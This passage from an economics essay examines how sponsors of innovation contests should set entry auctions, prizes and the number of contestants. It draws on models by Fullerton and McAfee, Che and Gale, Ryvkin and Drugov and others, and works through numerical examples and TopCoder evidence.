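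A sponsor who doesn't know the firms' costs might auction places in the contest. It would then need to choose only the number of places, because the bids would set the entry fee. The highest bidders would enter, each paying the highest losing bid in a uniform-price auction or its own bid in a pay-your-bid auction. Either auction may fail to pick the firms that expect to do best.

### Why a good contestant may bid too little

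McAfee (1998), in *Auctioning Capacity*, illustrates the problem with a "birthdate tournament". Several people bid to enter. The two highest bidders get in and pay the third-highest bid. The entrant whose birthday falls later in the year then wins $10.

Suppose that people with later birthdays bid more. Someone born on 7 December would then do better to bid less, even though their excellent chance against a random opponent might seem a reason to bid a lot. Lowering a bid slightly matters only if the bidder loses their place in the contest as a result, which happens when they are almost tied with the best person left out. The other entrant must then have bid more and have a later birthday, so the person born on 7 December would pay to enter and win nothing.

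The same reasoning applies to every birthday, so all the bids fall to zero. That isn't an equilibrium either, because anybody could then secure a place by bidding one cent. So the auction has no equilibrium in which the people with the latest birthdays reliably get in.

Radio licences can raise the same problem. McAfee (1999), in *Four Issues in Auctions and Market Design*, considers a government that sells three licences in a market that can support only two firms. The weakest of the three winners, which only just won its licence, will go out of business and lose what it paid, so it would rather have lost the auction.

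In a research tournament the weakest entrant still has some chance of winning, so the problem is less severe. With two places, if a firm has cost c and its rival has a lower cost r, the firm's profit is P·(r/(r + c))², which depends only on the ratio of the two costs. A firm with a cost of £2 million earns a ninth of the prize against a rival with a cost of £1 million, and it would earn the same if both costs were halved.

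In a uniform-price auction, a firm bids what a place would be worth to it as the weaker entrant. A lower cost helps the firm against any given rival, but if the firm is still the weaker of the two, its rival's cost must be lower still. These effects can cancel exactly. If costs are equally likely to be anywhere from zero to £2 million, the ratio of the stronger rival's cost to the firm's own (r/c) is equally likely to be anything from zero to one, whatever the firm's own cost. Every firm then bids about 11 per cent of the prize, or £250,000 when the prize is £2.2 million. The sponsor cannot tell from these bids which firms have the lowest costs, so the auction selects entrants no better than a lottery would.

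If costs are instead equally likely to be anywhere from £1 million to £2 million, the auction works. A firm with a cost near £1 million knows that no rival's cost can be much lower, so it bids close to £550,000, while a firm with a cost of £2 million bids about £400,000.

Fullerton and McAfee give a general test for whether the uniform-price auction selects the lowest-cost firms. Let H(c) be the probability that a firm's cost is below c, and h(c) the density at c. The auction selects the lowest-cost firms if c·h(c)/H(c) falls as c rises. This expression is roughly the percentage increase in the number of firms with costs below c when c rises by one per cent. If it rises with c, which can happen when very efficient firms are rare and most firms have costs near the top of the range, higher-cost firms would want to bid more than lower-cost ones, and the auction can't reliably select the lowest-cost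 firms.

A pay-your-bid auction has the same problem. Each firm's bid would be an average of what weaker firms would offer in the uniform-price auction, so if those offers don't rise with ability, the bids won't either.

### When one firm is already ahead

The uniform-price auction always fails if the firms have the same costs but start with innovations of different quality. If the best starting innovation is good enough, all research stops, because another try is too unlikely to beat it. The firm that was best on entry then wins, in what is called a birthdate tournament. Fullerton and McAfee find that this happens when a single try has a probability of at least e^(−c/P) of falling short of the leader's innovation.

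In one of Fullerton and McAfee's examples, two firms compete and a unit of research costs a tenth of the prize. If the leader's starting innovation is better than about 70 per cent of the possible ones, the leader does no research but its rival still does. If it is better than about 90 per cent, neither firm does any.

The rival may gain from the leader's head start. If both firms start with nothing, each does 2.5 units of research and expects to earn a quarter of the prize. If the leader starts at the 70 per cent mark, it does no research, while the rival does about 3.6 units and expects to earn about 36 per cent of the prize. The two firms do less research in total, so both can be better off. Above that mark, the rival's profit falls as the leader's head start grows. A place in the tournament can therefore become more or less valuable as the other entrant improves, and an auction has to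 work in both cases.

### An auction in which losers pay

Fullerton and McAfee's solution is a "contestant-selection auction", in which every bidder pays its bid whether or not it gets a place. The highest bidders enter, and the sponsor gives each of them a small interim prize before the tournament begins.

Firms now pay their bids even if they lose, so a firm saves nothing by narrowly missing a place, and a place is worth having even for the weakest entrant. When a firm raises its bid a little, it pays the increase for certain and gains a slightly better chance of entering. In equilibrium, its bid equals the sum of these small gains over all the weaker firms it outbids. A better firm outbids more of them, so it bids more, even if outbidding each one is worth no more to it than to the others.

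Suppose again that costs are spread evenly from zero to £2 million, and that three firms bid for two places in a tournament with a £2.2 million prize. In the uniform-price auction, every firm bids £250,000. If every firm has to pay its bid whether or not it gets a place, each bids £250,000 multiplied by its probability of getting one. A firm with a cost of £0.5 million then bids about £235,000, one with a cost of £1 million bids about £188,000, and one with a cost of £2 million bids nothing. Because bids fall as costs rise, the two firms with the lowest costs always get in.

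The interim prize covers cases like the birthdate tournament, where a place is worth nothing to the weakest entrant and a firm would otherwise have no reason to outbid anybody. The prize costs the sponsor nothing on average. If the two entrants each receive £10,000, the three firms' bids rise by an average of £20,000 in total. Fullerton and McAfee also prove that the whole arrangement costs the sponsor the same on average as a uniform-price auction when that auction works.

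*Efficient and Optimal Mechanisms with Private Information*, a later paper on selling entry rights, reaches a similar conclusion by a different approach. In its setting, uniform-price and pay-your-bid auctions again fail, and all-pay auctions succeed because the sponsor can work out the firms' entry costs from their bids. The paper also finds that a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, which charges each participant for the loss it imposes on the others, can select the right entrants.

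In Giebe's tournament, ordinary auctions select the best firms without the all-pay rule, at least in the equilibrium he studies. Each contestant tops up its expertise to the same total number of tries, so the value of a place depends only on the firm's own expertise, not on who else gets in. A sponsor would have to know which kind of advantage its applicants have before it could rely on an ordinary auction.

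All-pay auctions are also hard to use. McAfee wrote in 1999 that he knew of none in practice, although economists used them to model lobbying and corruption. His 1998 slides list "payment without permit" as a political drawback. A government that took £188,000 from a firm and then refused it a place could expect complaints, even if it had selected well.

Procurement has something similar, though. Giebe notes that buyers often announce a shortlisting procedure in which firms have to write detailed proposals or build prototypes, and he suggests treating the cost of this work as the bid. Proposals might therefore help a buyer select good firms without an auction. But the firms spend this money on the work, so the buyer doesn't receive it and would have to pay the whole prize itself. With the costs of £1 million, £1.2 million and £1.5 million, the buyer would then do better to shortlist three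 firms than two.

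## Che and Gale: two contestants when no entry fee can be charged

In the example with costs of £1 million, £1.2 million and £1.5 million, a sponsor who could not charge entry fees did better with three contestants than with two. Che and Gale also rule out entry fees, but they conclude that two is the right number, even when all the contestants are equally good. They reach this conclusion because research in their model involves no luck.

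### Letting the suppliers name the prize

Che and Gale call the sponsor a buyer and the contestants suppliers. Quality follows directly from effort, so a supplier that spends enough on an engine is sure to get a good one. As in Taylor's model, a court can verify neither the effort nor the quality. The suppliers have no other customers.

*Inducing Variety*, by Letina and Schmutzler, describes the family of contests from which the buyer chooses. The buyer announces which prices are allowed, the suppliers do their research, and each then asks for one of the allowed prices. The buyer picks a supplier and pays the price it asked for. If only one price is allowed, this is a fixed-prize tournament like the one at Rainhill. If any price is allowed, it is an auction in which the suppliers bid their own prizes, and a price ceiling gives something in between. A court can enforce any of these contests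 without judging quality.

Che and Gale find that, within a large class of contests, the buyer does best with an auction between two suppliers. The buyer takes the offer with the largest surplus, meaning quality minus price. A supplier whose engine is worth £1,000 more than its rival's can therefore charge £1,000 more and still make an equally good offer, so the auction rewards quality even when no court could measure it. With a fixed prize, the winner would earn the same however much better its engine was.

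### An example with equal suppliers

Suppose an innovation worth £x million to the buyer costs any supplier £x²/2 million to produce. This cost formula is invented, and the figures here are new calculations from Che and Gale's model. Improving the innovation is worthwhile until adding another £1 of value costs £1, which happens at x = 1. The ideal innovation is therefore worth £1 million, costs £500,000 and creates a surplus of £500,000. But a lone supplier could ask for the full £1 million, and the buyer would gain nothing.

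Now consider a supplier with rivals. It wants to offer the buyer a surplus of s, and it expects such an offer to win with probability π. It can make the offer with any quality x by asking for a price of x − s, so its expected gain is

π·(x − s) − x²/2.

One more pound of quality lets the supplier ask for one more pound, which it collects with probability π. The extra quality costs it x pounds, so it chooses x = π. As in the all-pay auction, identical suppliers choose at random in equilibrium and gain nothing on average. Setting the gain to zero with π = x gives s = x/2. Each supplier therefore asks for half of what its innovation is worth and wins with probability

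π = 2s.

If offers win with this probability, the expected gain from any quality and any offer is −(x − 2s)²/2. A supplier can at best break even, and does so only by asking for half of what its innovation is worth. For example, a supplier that has spent £180,000 on an innovation worth £600,000 asks for £300,000 and gets it 60 per cent of the time, so it receives £180,000 on average.

Let G(s) be the probability that a given supplier offers s or less. An offer of s beats n − 1 rivals with probability G(s)^(n−1), which must equal 2s, so G(s) = (2s)^(1/(n−1)). The best of all n offers is s or less with probability (2s)^(n/(n−1)), for s between zero and one half. The buyer's average surplus is the area above the graph of this probability:

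1/2 − (n − 1)/(2(2n − 1)) = n/(2(2n − 1)).

The buyer's surplus is 1/3 with two suppliers and 0.30 with three, and it falls towards 1/4 as the number of suppliers grows. *The optimal design of rewards in contests* (Kaplan and Wettstein, 2010) studies a buyer whose prize depends on the winner's quality. It shows that with identical suppliers, the best such prize leads to the same behaviour and payoffs as Che and Gale's auction. Its general formula for the buyer's surplus therefore provides a check, and with a cost of x²/2 it also gives n/(2(2n − 1)).

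| Suppliers | Average surplus offered by each | Average quality of the winner | Buyer's average surplus in the auction | Buyer's average surplus with the best fixed prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | £250,000 | £667,000 | £333,000 | £320,000 |
| 3 | £167,000 | £600,000 | £300,000 | £281,000 |
| 10 | £50,000 | £526,000 | £263,000 | £238,000 |
| Very many | close to £0 | £500,000 | £250,000 | £222,000 |

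### Why a third supplier hurts the buyer

An offer of s wins with probability 2s, however many suppliers there are. So the best offer among any supplier's rivals is always equally likely to be anything from £0 to £500,000. A single rival spreads its offers evenly over that range. If there are two rivals, each must make lower offers, so that the better of the two is no better on average than a single rival's offer.

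The buyer can choose between any one supplier's offer and the best offer from the rest. The best of the rest is equally good however many suppliers compete, but the one remaining offer gets worse as suppliers are added, averaging £250,000 with two and £50,000 with ten. The chance that a given supplier offers less than £100,000 is 20 per cent with two suppliers, 45 per cent with three and 84 per cent with ten. The extra offers don't make up for this, because the chance that every offer is below £100,000 also rises, from 4 per cent with two suppliers to 9 per cent with three and 17 per cent with ten.

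Che and Gale's reason for wanting two contestants differs from Fullerton and McAfee's, which depended on entry fees. Here an extra supplier does harm by making the others more cautious about spending money on work that only the winner can sell.

Going from two suppliers to ten costs the buyer only about a fifth of its surplus, though, whereas going from two to one costs it everything. A buyer who fears that a supplier may drop out might therefore prefer to invite three. Suppose each invited supplier has a 10 per cent chance of withdrawing before the research starts, and the others know when one has. The buyer then gets £270,000 on average if it invites two and £300,000 if it invites three. Inviting three is better whenever the chance of withdrawal is above about 5 per cent.

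### The auction against a fixed prize

In the example, the buyer's best fixed prize for two suppliers is £320,000, which leaves the buyer £13,000 worse off than the auction would. To match the auction's average quality of £667,000, the buyer would have to offer £347,000, while the auction pays £333,000 on average. The auction does better because the price falls when the winning innovation is mediocre. Kaplan and Wettstein show that a fixed prize can match the best quality-dependent prize only if costs rise exponentially with quality and there is a fixed cost of taking part.

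Fullerton, Linster and colleagues (2002), who also ran the student tournaments, tested a combination of the two designs in *Using Auctions To Reward Tournament Winners*. They ended a research tournament with a first-price auction in which each bid consisted of a quality and a price. Their experiments support the prediction that this generally lowers the sponsor's spending on prizes compared with a fixed prize. That is encouraging for the auction, but the sponsor gains only if the value of any lost quality is less than the saving.

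Kaplan and Wettstein note that if the suppliers are identical, a buyer who holds an auction doesn't need to know their costs, because competition sets the price. But they also note that the buyer must be prepared to buy the worse innovation if its price is low enough. This should not happen in equilibrium, where the supplier with the best innovation also offers the largest surplus, but suppliers do make mistakes. A public buyer might struggle to explain why it bought the second-best engine, and it could not renegotiate the price of the best one without undermining the auction.

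### Handicapping the better supplier

Che and Gale find that when suppliers have different costs, the buyer should invite the two most efficient ones and handicap the better of them by limiting the price it may ask.

Kaplan and Wettstein consider a better supplier with the cost x²/2 from the example above and a weaker one with a cost of (2/3)x^(3/2). An innovation worth £1 million costs the better supplier £500,000 and the weaker one £667,000.

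Without a handicap, the weaker supplier can offer the buyer a surplus of at most £333,000, even if it gives up all its profit. The better supplier can match this by asking £667,000 for a £1 million innovation, which would earn it £167,000 for certain. The weaker supplier has so little chance of making money that it does no research 58 per cent of the time. The buyer's average surplus in the model is about £152,000.

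In this example, the buyer can remove the better supplier's profit by limiting its price to about £89,000, while letting the weaker supplier ask for any price. The weaker supplier now always does some research, and its average offer rises from £75,000 to £195,000. The better supplier's average offer stays at £111,000, because its offers must still leave the weaker one just breaking even. The buyer's surplus rises to £220,000, and the whole increase comes from the weaker supplier. *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (2021) describes more generally how handicapping the player with the better technology makes the weaker player more aggressive.

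The buyer could also have excluded the better supplier. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993) show that the organiser of an all-pay auction can gain from keeping out the strongest bidder. If the buyer replaced the better supplier with a second supplier like the weaker one, the buyer's surplus would be £167,000. This is slightly more than in the contest with no handicap but well below the £220,000 in the contest with a handicap. Exclusion removes the lead that discourages the weaker supplier, but the buyer also loses the benefit of the better supplier's low costs.

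A handicap is harder to run than an ordinary auction. The buyer needs to know which supplier is better and by how much to set the right limit. It must also be free to treat the two differently, which Kaplan and Wettstein think could be politically difficult. They show that if prizes could depend on quality, a separate prize schedule for each supplier would give the buyer £233,000. In this example, a single schedule based on both suppliers' qualities would give the buyer as much without openly favouring either supplier. But a court would have to be able to verify those qualities, and Che and Gale assume it can't.

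### Research with luck

The most important assumption is that the same effort always produces the same quality. If luck also affects quality, one supplier may be far ahead without working any harder, and in an auction it can charge for its whole lead.

A model in Ding and Wolfstetter (2009), *Prizes and Lemons*, illustrates this. Two suppliers each pay for one random draw, and in the auction the winner receives the difference between the two results. Suppose that a draw costs £50,000 and is equally likely to be worth anything from £0 to £1 million. The better result is then worth £667,000 on average and the other £333,000. A fixed prize of £100,000 is enough for both suppliers to take part, and it leaves the buyer with £567,000 on average. In the auction, the winner receives £333,000 on average, so the buyer keeps only £333,000. Each supplier then earns an average rent of about £117,000,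 which the buyer could recover by charging an entry fee if that were possible.

This comparison is biased against the auction, because suppliers limited to one draw can't respond to better incentives. *Fixed-prize tournaments versus first-price auctions in innovation contests* (2005), a working paper that became Schöttner (2008), also finds that a buyer who can't charge entry fees may prefer a fixed prize. In its model, two identical firms choose their effort, but if luck is important enough, the rents they earn in an auction can outweigh the auction's advantages. Luck also weakens the case for admitting only two suppliers, because a third would reduce the winner's lead.

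### Suppliers with another way to sell

Che and Gale assume that suppliers can sell to the buyer only through the contest. Ding and Wolfstetter describe a case where that assumption failed. The firm Phelan & Collander offered $10,000 for a substitute for ivory in billiard balls, which encouraged John Wesley Hyatt to develop celluloid. Instead of claiming the prize, he patented celluloid in 1869 and licensed it for products ranging from film to dental plates.

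A supplier may bypass the contest even if nobody else wants its innovation. It can wait until the contest is over and then bargain with the buyer, who will find it hard to refuse something valuable. Ding and Wolfstetter assume the two would split the gain equally. With the same random draws as before, the buyer would have to offer a fixed prize of £250,000 to stop suppliers from ever holding back an innovation. The buyer does better with a prize of only £62,500, although suppliers then hold back every innovation worth more than £500,000. The buyer's average surplus is £432,000, compared with £567,000 if it could commit not to bargain.

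An auction doesn't have this problem when entry is free, because a supplier that bids can charge for its whole lead over its rival, while one that bargains gets only half. But the buyer keeps only £333,000, so in this example the fixed prize is still better despite the bypassing. If the buyer can charge entry fees, the auction brings in £500,000. Ding and Wolfstetter show that a fixed-prize tournament with a suitable fee can always match the auction's profit, and that a fixed prize does strictly better for some distributions of quality.

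### When nobody knows which approach will work

In Che and Gale's model, suppliers know how to achieve any given quality and only decide how much to spend. Letina and Schmutzler instead assume that the cost of research is fixed but nobody knows which approach is best. The Longitude Prize of 1714, for a way to find a ship's position at sea, attracted one approach based on the moon and another based on an accurate clock. A buyer facing this uncertainty wants suppliers to try different approaches.

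Suppose the possible approaches lie along a line, and the best one is equally likely to be anywhere on it. An innovation is worth £1 million if the supplier has chosen the best approach. Its value falls steadily with the distance between the chosen approach and the best one, down to £200,000 if they are at opposite ends of the line. Research costs each of two suppliers £100,000. With these invented numbers, Letina and Schmutzler's model gives the following results.

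With a fixed prize, both suppliers choose the middle of the line, since a supplier that moved away from it would be less likely to win. The innovation is worth £800,000 on average. The prize must be at least £200,000 to cover the suppliers' costs, so the buyer keeps at most £600,000 on average.

In an auction, a supplier earns nothing if its innovation is the same as its rival's. The suppliers therefore move apart, to a quarter and three quarters of the way along the line, which is the best arrangement for finding a good innovation. The average value rises to £900,000, but the winner charges an average of £300,000 for its lead over the rival, so the buyer again keeps £600,000.

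Letina and Schmutzler prefer a "bonus tournament", in which the buyer allows only two prices, which would be zero and £400,000 in the example. A supplier can win at the higher price only if it is at least £400,000 ahead, which happens half the time. The suppliers spread out as they do in the auction, but the average payment is only £200,000, which just covers their costs. The buyer keeps £700,000.

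The freedom to name any price, which helps the buyer in Che and Gale's model, can cost the buyer money when it is uncertain which approach is best. Letina and Schmutzler also find that the buyer may gain from inviting many suppliers instead of two. Their main model assumes that suppliers who enter can't neglect the work, which makes things easier for the buyer. When suppliers can shirk, they find that bonus tournaments can still be best if research isn't too expensive, but that no contest produces any variety of approaches once research costs are high enough.

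Suppliers may also differ in what they are good at. Protopappas and Rietzke (2025), in *Incentivizing variety in innovation contests with specialized suppliers*, find that a fixed prize can achieve the best possible result if and only if the suppliers' specialities are far enough apart and they are otherwise equal. An auction can achieve it whether or not those conditions hold, but only if the buyer may discriminate between suppliers, which Che and Gale's handicap also requires.

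## When more than two contestants give a better result

In Letina and Schmutzler's model, a buyer may want many suppliers because nobody knows which approach will work. Even when all suppliers take the same approach, an extra one can help if results depend partly on luck, because it may produce the best innovation without working harder than the others.

In Terwiesch and Xu's 2008 study, as Ozdenoren and Erkurt summarise it, an extra contestant has two opposing effects. The others put in less effort (the incentive effect), but the sponsor gets another independent try (the parallel-path effect). The parallel-path effect adds little in the models that favour two contestants, because luck plays no part in Che and Gale's model, and the sponsor in Fullerton and McAfee's model can buy as many tries as it wants from two firms.

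### What another try is worth

Suppose the deadline leaves each firm time to build only one engine, at a cost of £25. A firm can't work less hard without dropping out, so the incentive effect disappears. The railway offers a single prize equal to £25 times the number of firms it admits, which just covers the firms' total costs. It keeps the value of the best engine minus the prize.

The right number of firms depends on how much engines vary in value. In the thin-tailed case, an engine is equally likely to be worth anything from £0 to £1,000. In the heavy-tailed case, every engine is worth at least £250, and the chance that it is worth more than £x is (250/x)². Half of these engines are worth less than £354, but one in a hundred is worth more than £2,500. The average engine is worth £500 in both cases.

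| Firms | Thin tail: average best engine | Thin tail: railway keeps | Heavy tail: average best engine | Heavy tail: railway keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | £667 | £617 | £667 | £617 |
| 3 | £750 | £675 | £800 | £725 |
| 5 | £833 | £708 | £1,016 | £891 |
| 10 | £909 | £659 | £1,419 | £1,169 |
| 78 | £987 | −£963 | £3,920 | £1,970 |

With two firms, the railway does equally well whether the tail is thin or heavy. With a thin tail, it should admit five firms, because the best engine is then worth close to the £1,000 limit and a sixth firm would add less than the £25 it costs. With a heavy tail, it should admit 78, because doubling the number of firms raises the average value of the best engine by about 40 per cent, however many there already are.

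These averages are a poor guide for a sponsor that will run only one contest. A few exceptionally valuable engines raise the £3,920 average considerably. More than a quarter of the time, the best of the 78 engines is worth less than the £1,950 prize.

### How a deadline changes the answer

In Ozdenoren and Erkurt's model, firms decide how many tries to make, so adding firms can reduce their effort. If each firm may build up to two engines, two firms can build at most four, however large the prize. With the heavy tail, the best of four engines is worth £914 on average.

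Now suppose ten firms are so discouraged that each builds only one engine. The best of their ten engines is still worth £1,419 on average, and a prize of £250 is enough to attract them. The railway keeps £1,169, which is more than two firms could give it even if they worked for nothing. With the thin tail, the same ten firms would leave it only £659, less than the £709 it can get from two firms by charging entry fees.

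Ozdenoren and Erkurt prove a general version of this for Pareto distributions, the family that includes the heavy-tailed engines. In this family, the chance that a result is better than x is proportional to x^(−1/t), where t measures how heavy the tail is. The engines above have a t of one half, and the average result becomes infinite when t reaches one. They show that for any number of contestants, there is a critical value of t below one, and the sponsor should admit more than that number if t is above the critical value. The result holds for any limit of two or more draws if contestants can go back to an earlier draw. It also holds whether the sponsor cares only about its own gain or counts the contestants' gains too.

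The critical value approaches one as the deadline gets longer. Without a deadline, two firms are best again, even with a heavy tail. In the example, a prize of about £2,200 would lead two firms to build 44 engines each on average. The railway would keep about £2,200 after paying the prize, more than the £1,970 it gets from 78 firms with one engine each.

Admitting more contestants therefore partly makes up for having less time. Ozdenoren and Erkurt suggest that this may be why governments backed several Covid-19 vaccines at once, while breakthroughs such as CRISPR gene editing tend to come from small groups with long time horizons. These examples are consistent with the model but don't show that it is correct.

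Contests run by TopCoder, a programming contest company, provide some evidence for the parallel-path effect. *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments* (Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, 2015) summarises a 2011 study of them by Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani. Adding competitors widened the range of solutions, and did so more for problems where it was less certain what a solution would look like.

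### Less effort but better luck

The incentive and parallel-path effects can be measured against each other in a model by Ryvkin and Drugov (2020), in *The shape of luck and competition in winner-take-all tournaments*. The quality of a submission is the contestant's effort plus a random amount of luck, and the best submission wins. The contestants are equally able and make the same effort in equilibrium, so the luckiest one wins. The average quality of the best submission is therefore

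effort of each contestant + average luck of the luckiest.

The first term may fall as the field grows, while the second always rises. One of their examples uses the Gumbel distribution, which is bell-shaped with a longer tail on the lucky side and also underlies the lottery contest. The table gives the figures for that example in points of quality. An effort of 100 points costs half the prize, and the standard deviation of luck is about 43 points.

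| Contestants | Effort of each | Average luck of the luckiest | Average best submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75.0 | 42.3 | 117.3 |
| 3 | 66.7 | 55.9 | 122.5 |
| 6 | 41.7 | 79.0 | 120.6 |
| 10 | 27.0 | 96.0 | 123.0 |
| 50 | 5.9 | 149.6 | 155.5 |

Two contestants give the worst result of all. Three do better than any number from four to nine, but ten do slightly better than three, and the best submission keeps improving after that. A sponsor that added contestants one at a time and stopped when the result got worse would settle on three, without discovering that fifty would be much better. (The prize is the same in every row, and fifty contestants cost the sponsor nothing extra. If it had to pay for each one's laboratory, it might well prefer three.)

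This assumes that the luck is in the research itself. If luck only affects how the judges rate the work, the sponsor doesn't benefit from a lucky winner. It receives only the effort, which in this example is highest with two contestants.

### Why some contestants try harder in a larger field

Ryvkin and Drugov show that both individual and total effort can rise, fall or change direction as contestants join, depending on how luck varies.

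A little extra effort changes the result only if the contestant would otherwise have tied with its best rival. Since everyone makes the same effort, a tie happens when the two have equal luck. With more rivals, the luckiest of them tends to be luckier, so the value of extra effort depends on how common that much luck is. If it is common, close finishes are common too, and extra effort is worth more. If it is very rare, the winner will probably be far ahead, and a little more effort is unlikely to matter.

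Let f(x) be the density of luck at x, which measures how common that amount is. The gain from a little more effort, as a share of the prize, is the average of f(x) when x is the best luck among the n − 1 rivals. If all amounts of luck within some range are equally common, this average is the same for every n, so the number of contestants has no effect on individual effort. If large amounts are more common than small ones, each contestant works harder as more contestants enter.

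Total effort depends on the failure rate, f(x)/(1 − F(x)), where F(x) is the probability that a contestant's luck is x or less and f is the corresponding density. Among contestants with luck of at least x, the failure rate measures how many barely reach x. The rate matters at the second-best luck because the winner has to beat the second-luckiest contestant. If the cost of effort rises with its square, total effort is proportional to the average failure rate at the second-best luck among all n contestants.

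Total effort grows with the number of contestants when the failure rate rises with luck, as it does for the normal and uniform distributions. The exponential distribution has a constant failure rate, so adding contestants doesn't change total effort. In a Pareto distribution, the failure rate falls as luck increases, so adding contestants reduces total effort.

The figures below apply these formulas to five kinds of luck. In the first and third rows, the density rises or falls in a straight line between the worst and best possible luck. The last row uses the same heavy tail as the engines.

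| How luck varies | Effort of each with ten contestants, compared with two | Total effort with ten, compared with two |
|---|---|---|
| Good luck is more common than bad | 42% higher | 7.1 times as much |
| All amounts are equally common | The same | 5 times as much |
| Bad luck is more common than good | 57% lower | 2.1 times as much |
| Exponential | 80% lower | The same |
| Heavy tail (Pareto) | 90% lower | About half as much |

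The first kind of luck might fit a task that usually goes well but occasionally goes badly wrong. Heavy-tailed luck better fits research in which most attempts achieve little.

Ryvkin and Drugov report a finding by Gerchak and He that if luck is symmetric, as in the normal distribution, each contestant makes the same effort whether there are two or three. A third contestant then adds another chance of good luck without reducing the effort of the first two, so for a given prize, three contestants produce a better best submission than two.

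### Heavy tails and the sponsor's aim

Ryvkin and Drugov conclude that restricting competition can help when luck has a heavy tail, whereas Ozdenoren and Erkurt find that heavy tails favour larger fields. The two results are compatible because the sponsor cares about total effort in the first and the best result in the second.

Admitting more firms can reduce total effort and still improve the best result. Suppose the prize is £500, and an engine is worth the amount added by effort plus an amount that depends on luck, with the same heavy tail as before. Adding £50 by effort costs a firm £40, and the cost rises with the square of the amount added. Two firms each add £50 by effort, while ten firms add only about £5 each, so the total added by effort falls from £100 to £51. But the average value of the best engine rises from £717 to £1,424, because the luckiest of ten firms gains much more from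 luck, on average, than the luckier of two.

A railway that will run only one engine should admit all ten contestants. The argument that heavy tails favor a small field applies to a sponsor that benefits from everyone's effort, such as a firm running a sales contest. Ryvkin and Drugov note that the value of inventions has a heavy tail, since breakthroughs are rare among many failures, so the difference between a sponsor that uses only the best entry and one that benefits from all the effort is likely to matter for research.

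Contestants may also not know how many rivals they have. About 40,000 teams registered for the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations, but many were inactive. Ryvkin and Drugov find that this uncertainty can raise or lower total effort. In the Gumbel example, total effort is 200 points when three contestants know there are three of them. When contestants know only that there are equally likely to be two or four of them, total effort averages 188. With the heavy-tailed engines, the same uncertainty raises total effort from £86 to £88.

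### Testing the shape of luck

In *On the Role of Group Size in Tournaments*, List, van Soest and colleagues (2020) derive a similar condition for individual effort, which rises with the number of contestants if good draws are common enough and falls if they are rare. They test this in a laboratory experiment, where they can choose the distribution of luck, and in a field experiment, where they use biological and economic models to work out the theory's predictions.

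The laboratory experiment had three versions, in which good draws of luck were more common than bad ones, equally common, or less common. According to Ryvkin and Drugov, as the number of players grew, individual effort changed roughly as the theory predicted, and total effort rose in all three versions. The published version of *On the role of group size in tournaments* reports "substantial support" for the theory in both the laboratory and the field.

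This is good evidence that the distribution of luck affects how people respond to extra rivals. But the experiment didn't test the more surprising prediction, that total effort can fall as contestants join. None of its three distributions had a heavy tail, and the failure rate rose with luck in all three, so total effort should have grown with the number of contestants in each. In 2020, Ryvkin and Drugov knew of no other study that had varied the shape of the distribution.

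### When nobody can tell who is good

The results so far are for equally able contestants. If abilities differ and each contestant knows only its own, a sponsor that admits two at random may get two weak ones. Admitting more improves the sponsor's chances of including a strong contestant, and can also make that contestant work harder.

Boudreau and colleagues explain why, using a model by Moldovanu and Sela in which the highest effort wins. Weak contestants have little chance of winning, so another rival hardly affects them. Middling contestants already compete closely with many others, and another rival makes their effort less worthwhile. Very able contestants can beat most others with little effort and expect a large rent. When another rival enters, they can give up some of this rent by working harder to stay ahead, much as the firms in Taylor's model search harder to protect theirs.

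Suppose abilities are equally likely to be anywhere from zero to one. A unit of effort costs £1 divided by the contestant's ability, so it costs £1 for a contestant of ability one and £2 for a contestant of ability one half. With a single prize of £500, the equilibrium efforts in their model are as follows.

| Contestants chosen at random | Effort at ability 0.5 | Effort at ability 1 | Average highest effort | Average total effort |
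|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63 | 250 | 125 | 167 |
| 3 | 42 | 333 | 167 | 250 |
| 10 | Under 1 | 450 | 225 | 409 |

When contestants were equally able, adding more of them to an all-pay auction lowered the highest effort. Here the highest effort nearly doubles as the number of contestants rises from two to ten, even though a contestant of middling ability makes almost no effort when there are ten.

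Boudreau and colleagues tested this pattern with 2,775 contestants in 755 cash-prize contests on TopCoder between 2005 and 2007. Contestants had 75 minutes to solve three programming problems. TopCoder assigned them at random to rooms of at most 20, each with its own first and second prizes, and opened as few rooms as this limit allowed. So 400 contestants would fill 20 rooms, but 401 would be split among 21 rooms of about 19. Room size therefore had little to do with how popular a contest was. When the number of contestants in a room rose from 17 to 19, scores barely changed for the weakest contestants, fell for middling ones and rose for the very best. More than 95 per cent of the observations were for skill levels at which the estimated effect was not positive, so average performance fell. Boudreau and colleagues then fitted the model to these data and used it to simulate other contest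 sizes, prizes and entry rules. But every room they observed had between 15 and 20 contestants, so a simulated contest between two people relies on the model far more than on the data.

A sponsor that wants the best submission may care more about the few contestants who improved than the many who got worse. But the problems were short, and a contestant who failed lost an evening at most. A laboratory that must commit years of work might be less willing to defend its lead.

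### Choosing the best applicants

A sponsor that can recognise ability has less reason to admit many contestants. In Liu and colleagues' model, the sponsor knows how many people have applied, but not how able they are, when it announces the prizes and the number of places. It then admits the most able applicants. Each admitted contestant knows their own ability and the number of places, but not the others' abilities.

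Applicants still learn something about their rivals from being admitted. Suppose there are three applicants, each equally likely to have any ability from zero to one, and the sponsor admits the two best. Before the selection, an applicant of ability one half thinks each rival has an even chance of being better. After getting in, the applicant puts that chance at two thirds for the remaining rival, because the sponsor rejected the weakest of the three. But the applicant now has only one rival to beat, so the chance of being the best rises from a quarter to a third.

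The shortlist therefore makes the remaining rival look stronger but the prize easier to win, and the contestants work harder. With a £500 prize, the highest effort averages 213 units if the sponsor admits the best two of the three contestants, and 167 if it admits all three. Total effort is also higher with the best two, at 311 units rather than 250. The sponsor should therefore admit only two if it can tell which two are best. If it can't, it should admit all three, because the highest effort averages only 125 units when two are picked at random.

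This need not contradict the TopCoder result, in which the best contestants worked harder when there were more rivals. There, an extra rival could be better than all the others, whereas an extra place on a shortlist goes to someone weaker than everyone already on it, so the strongest contestants have less reason to respond.

For large pools of applicants, Liu and colleagues recommend admitting two contestants to get the highest individual effort, but many more to get the most total effort. The best shortlist for total effort is about 10 per cent of applicants if abilities follow an exponential distribution and 15 per cent if they are spread evenly from zero to some maximum. With a thousand applicants, that means about 100 or 150 places. No distribution requires admitting more than about 32 per cent of applicants.

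They also state that admitting only two applicants raises effort by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of applicants, while with the shortlist that maximizes total effort, the factor grows in proportion to that number. Both comparisons are with a contest that admits everybody and gives the whole budget to the winner, so the second involves a change in the prizes as well as in the number of contestants.

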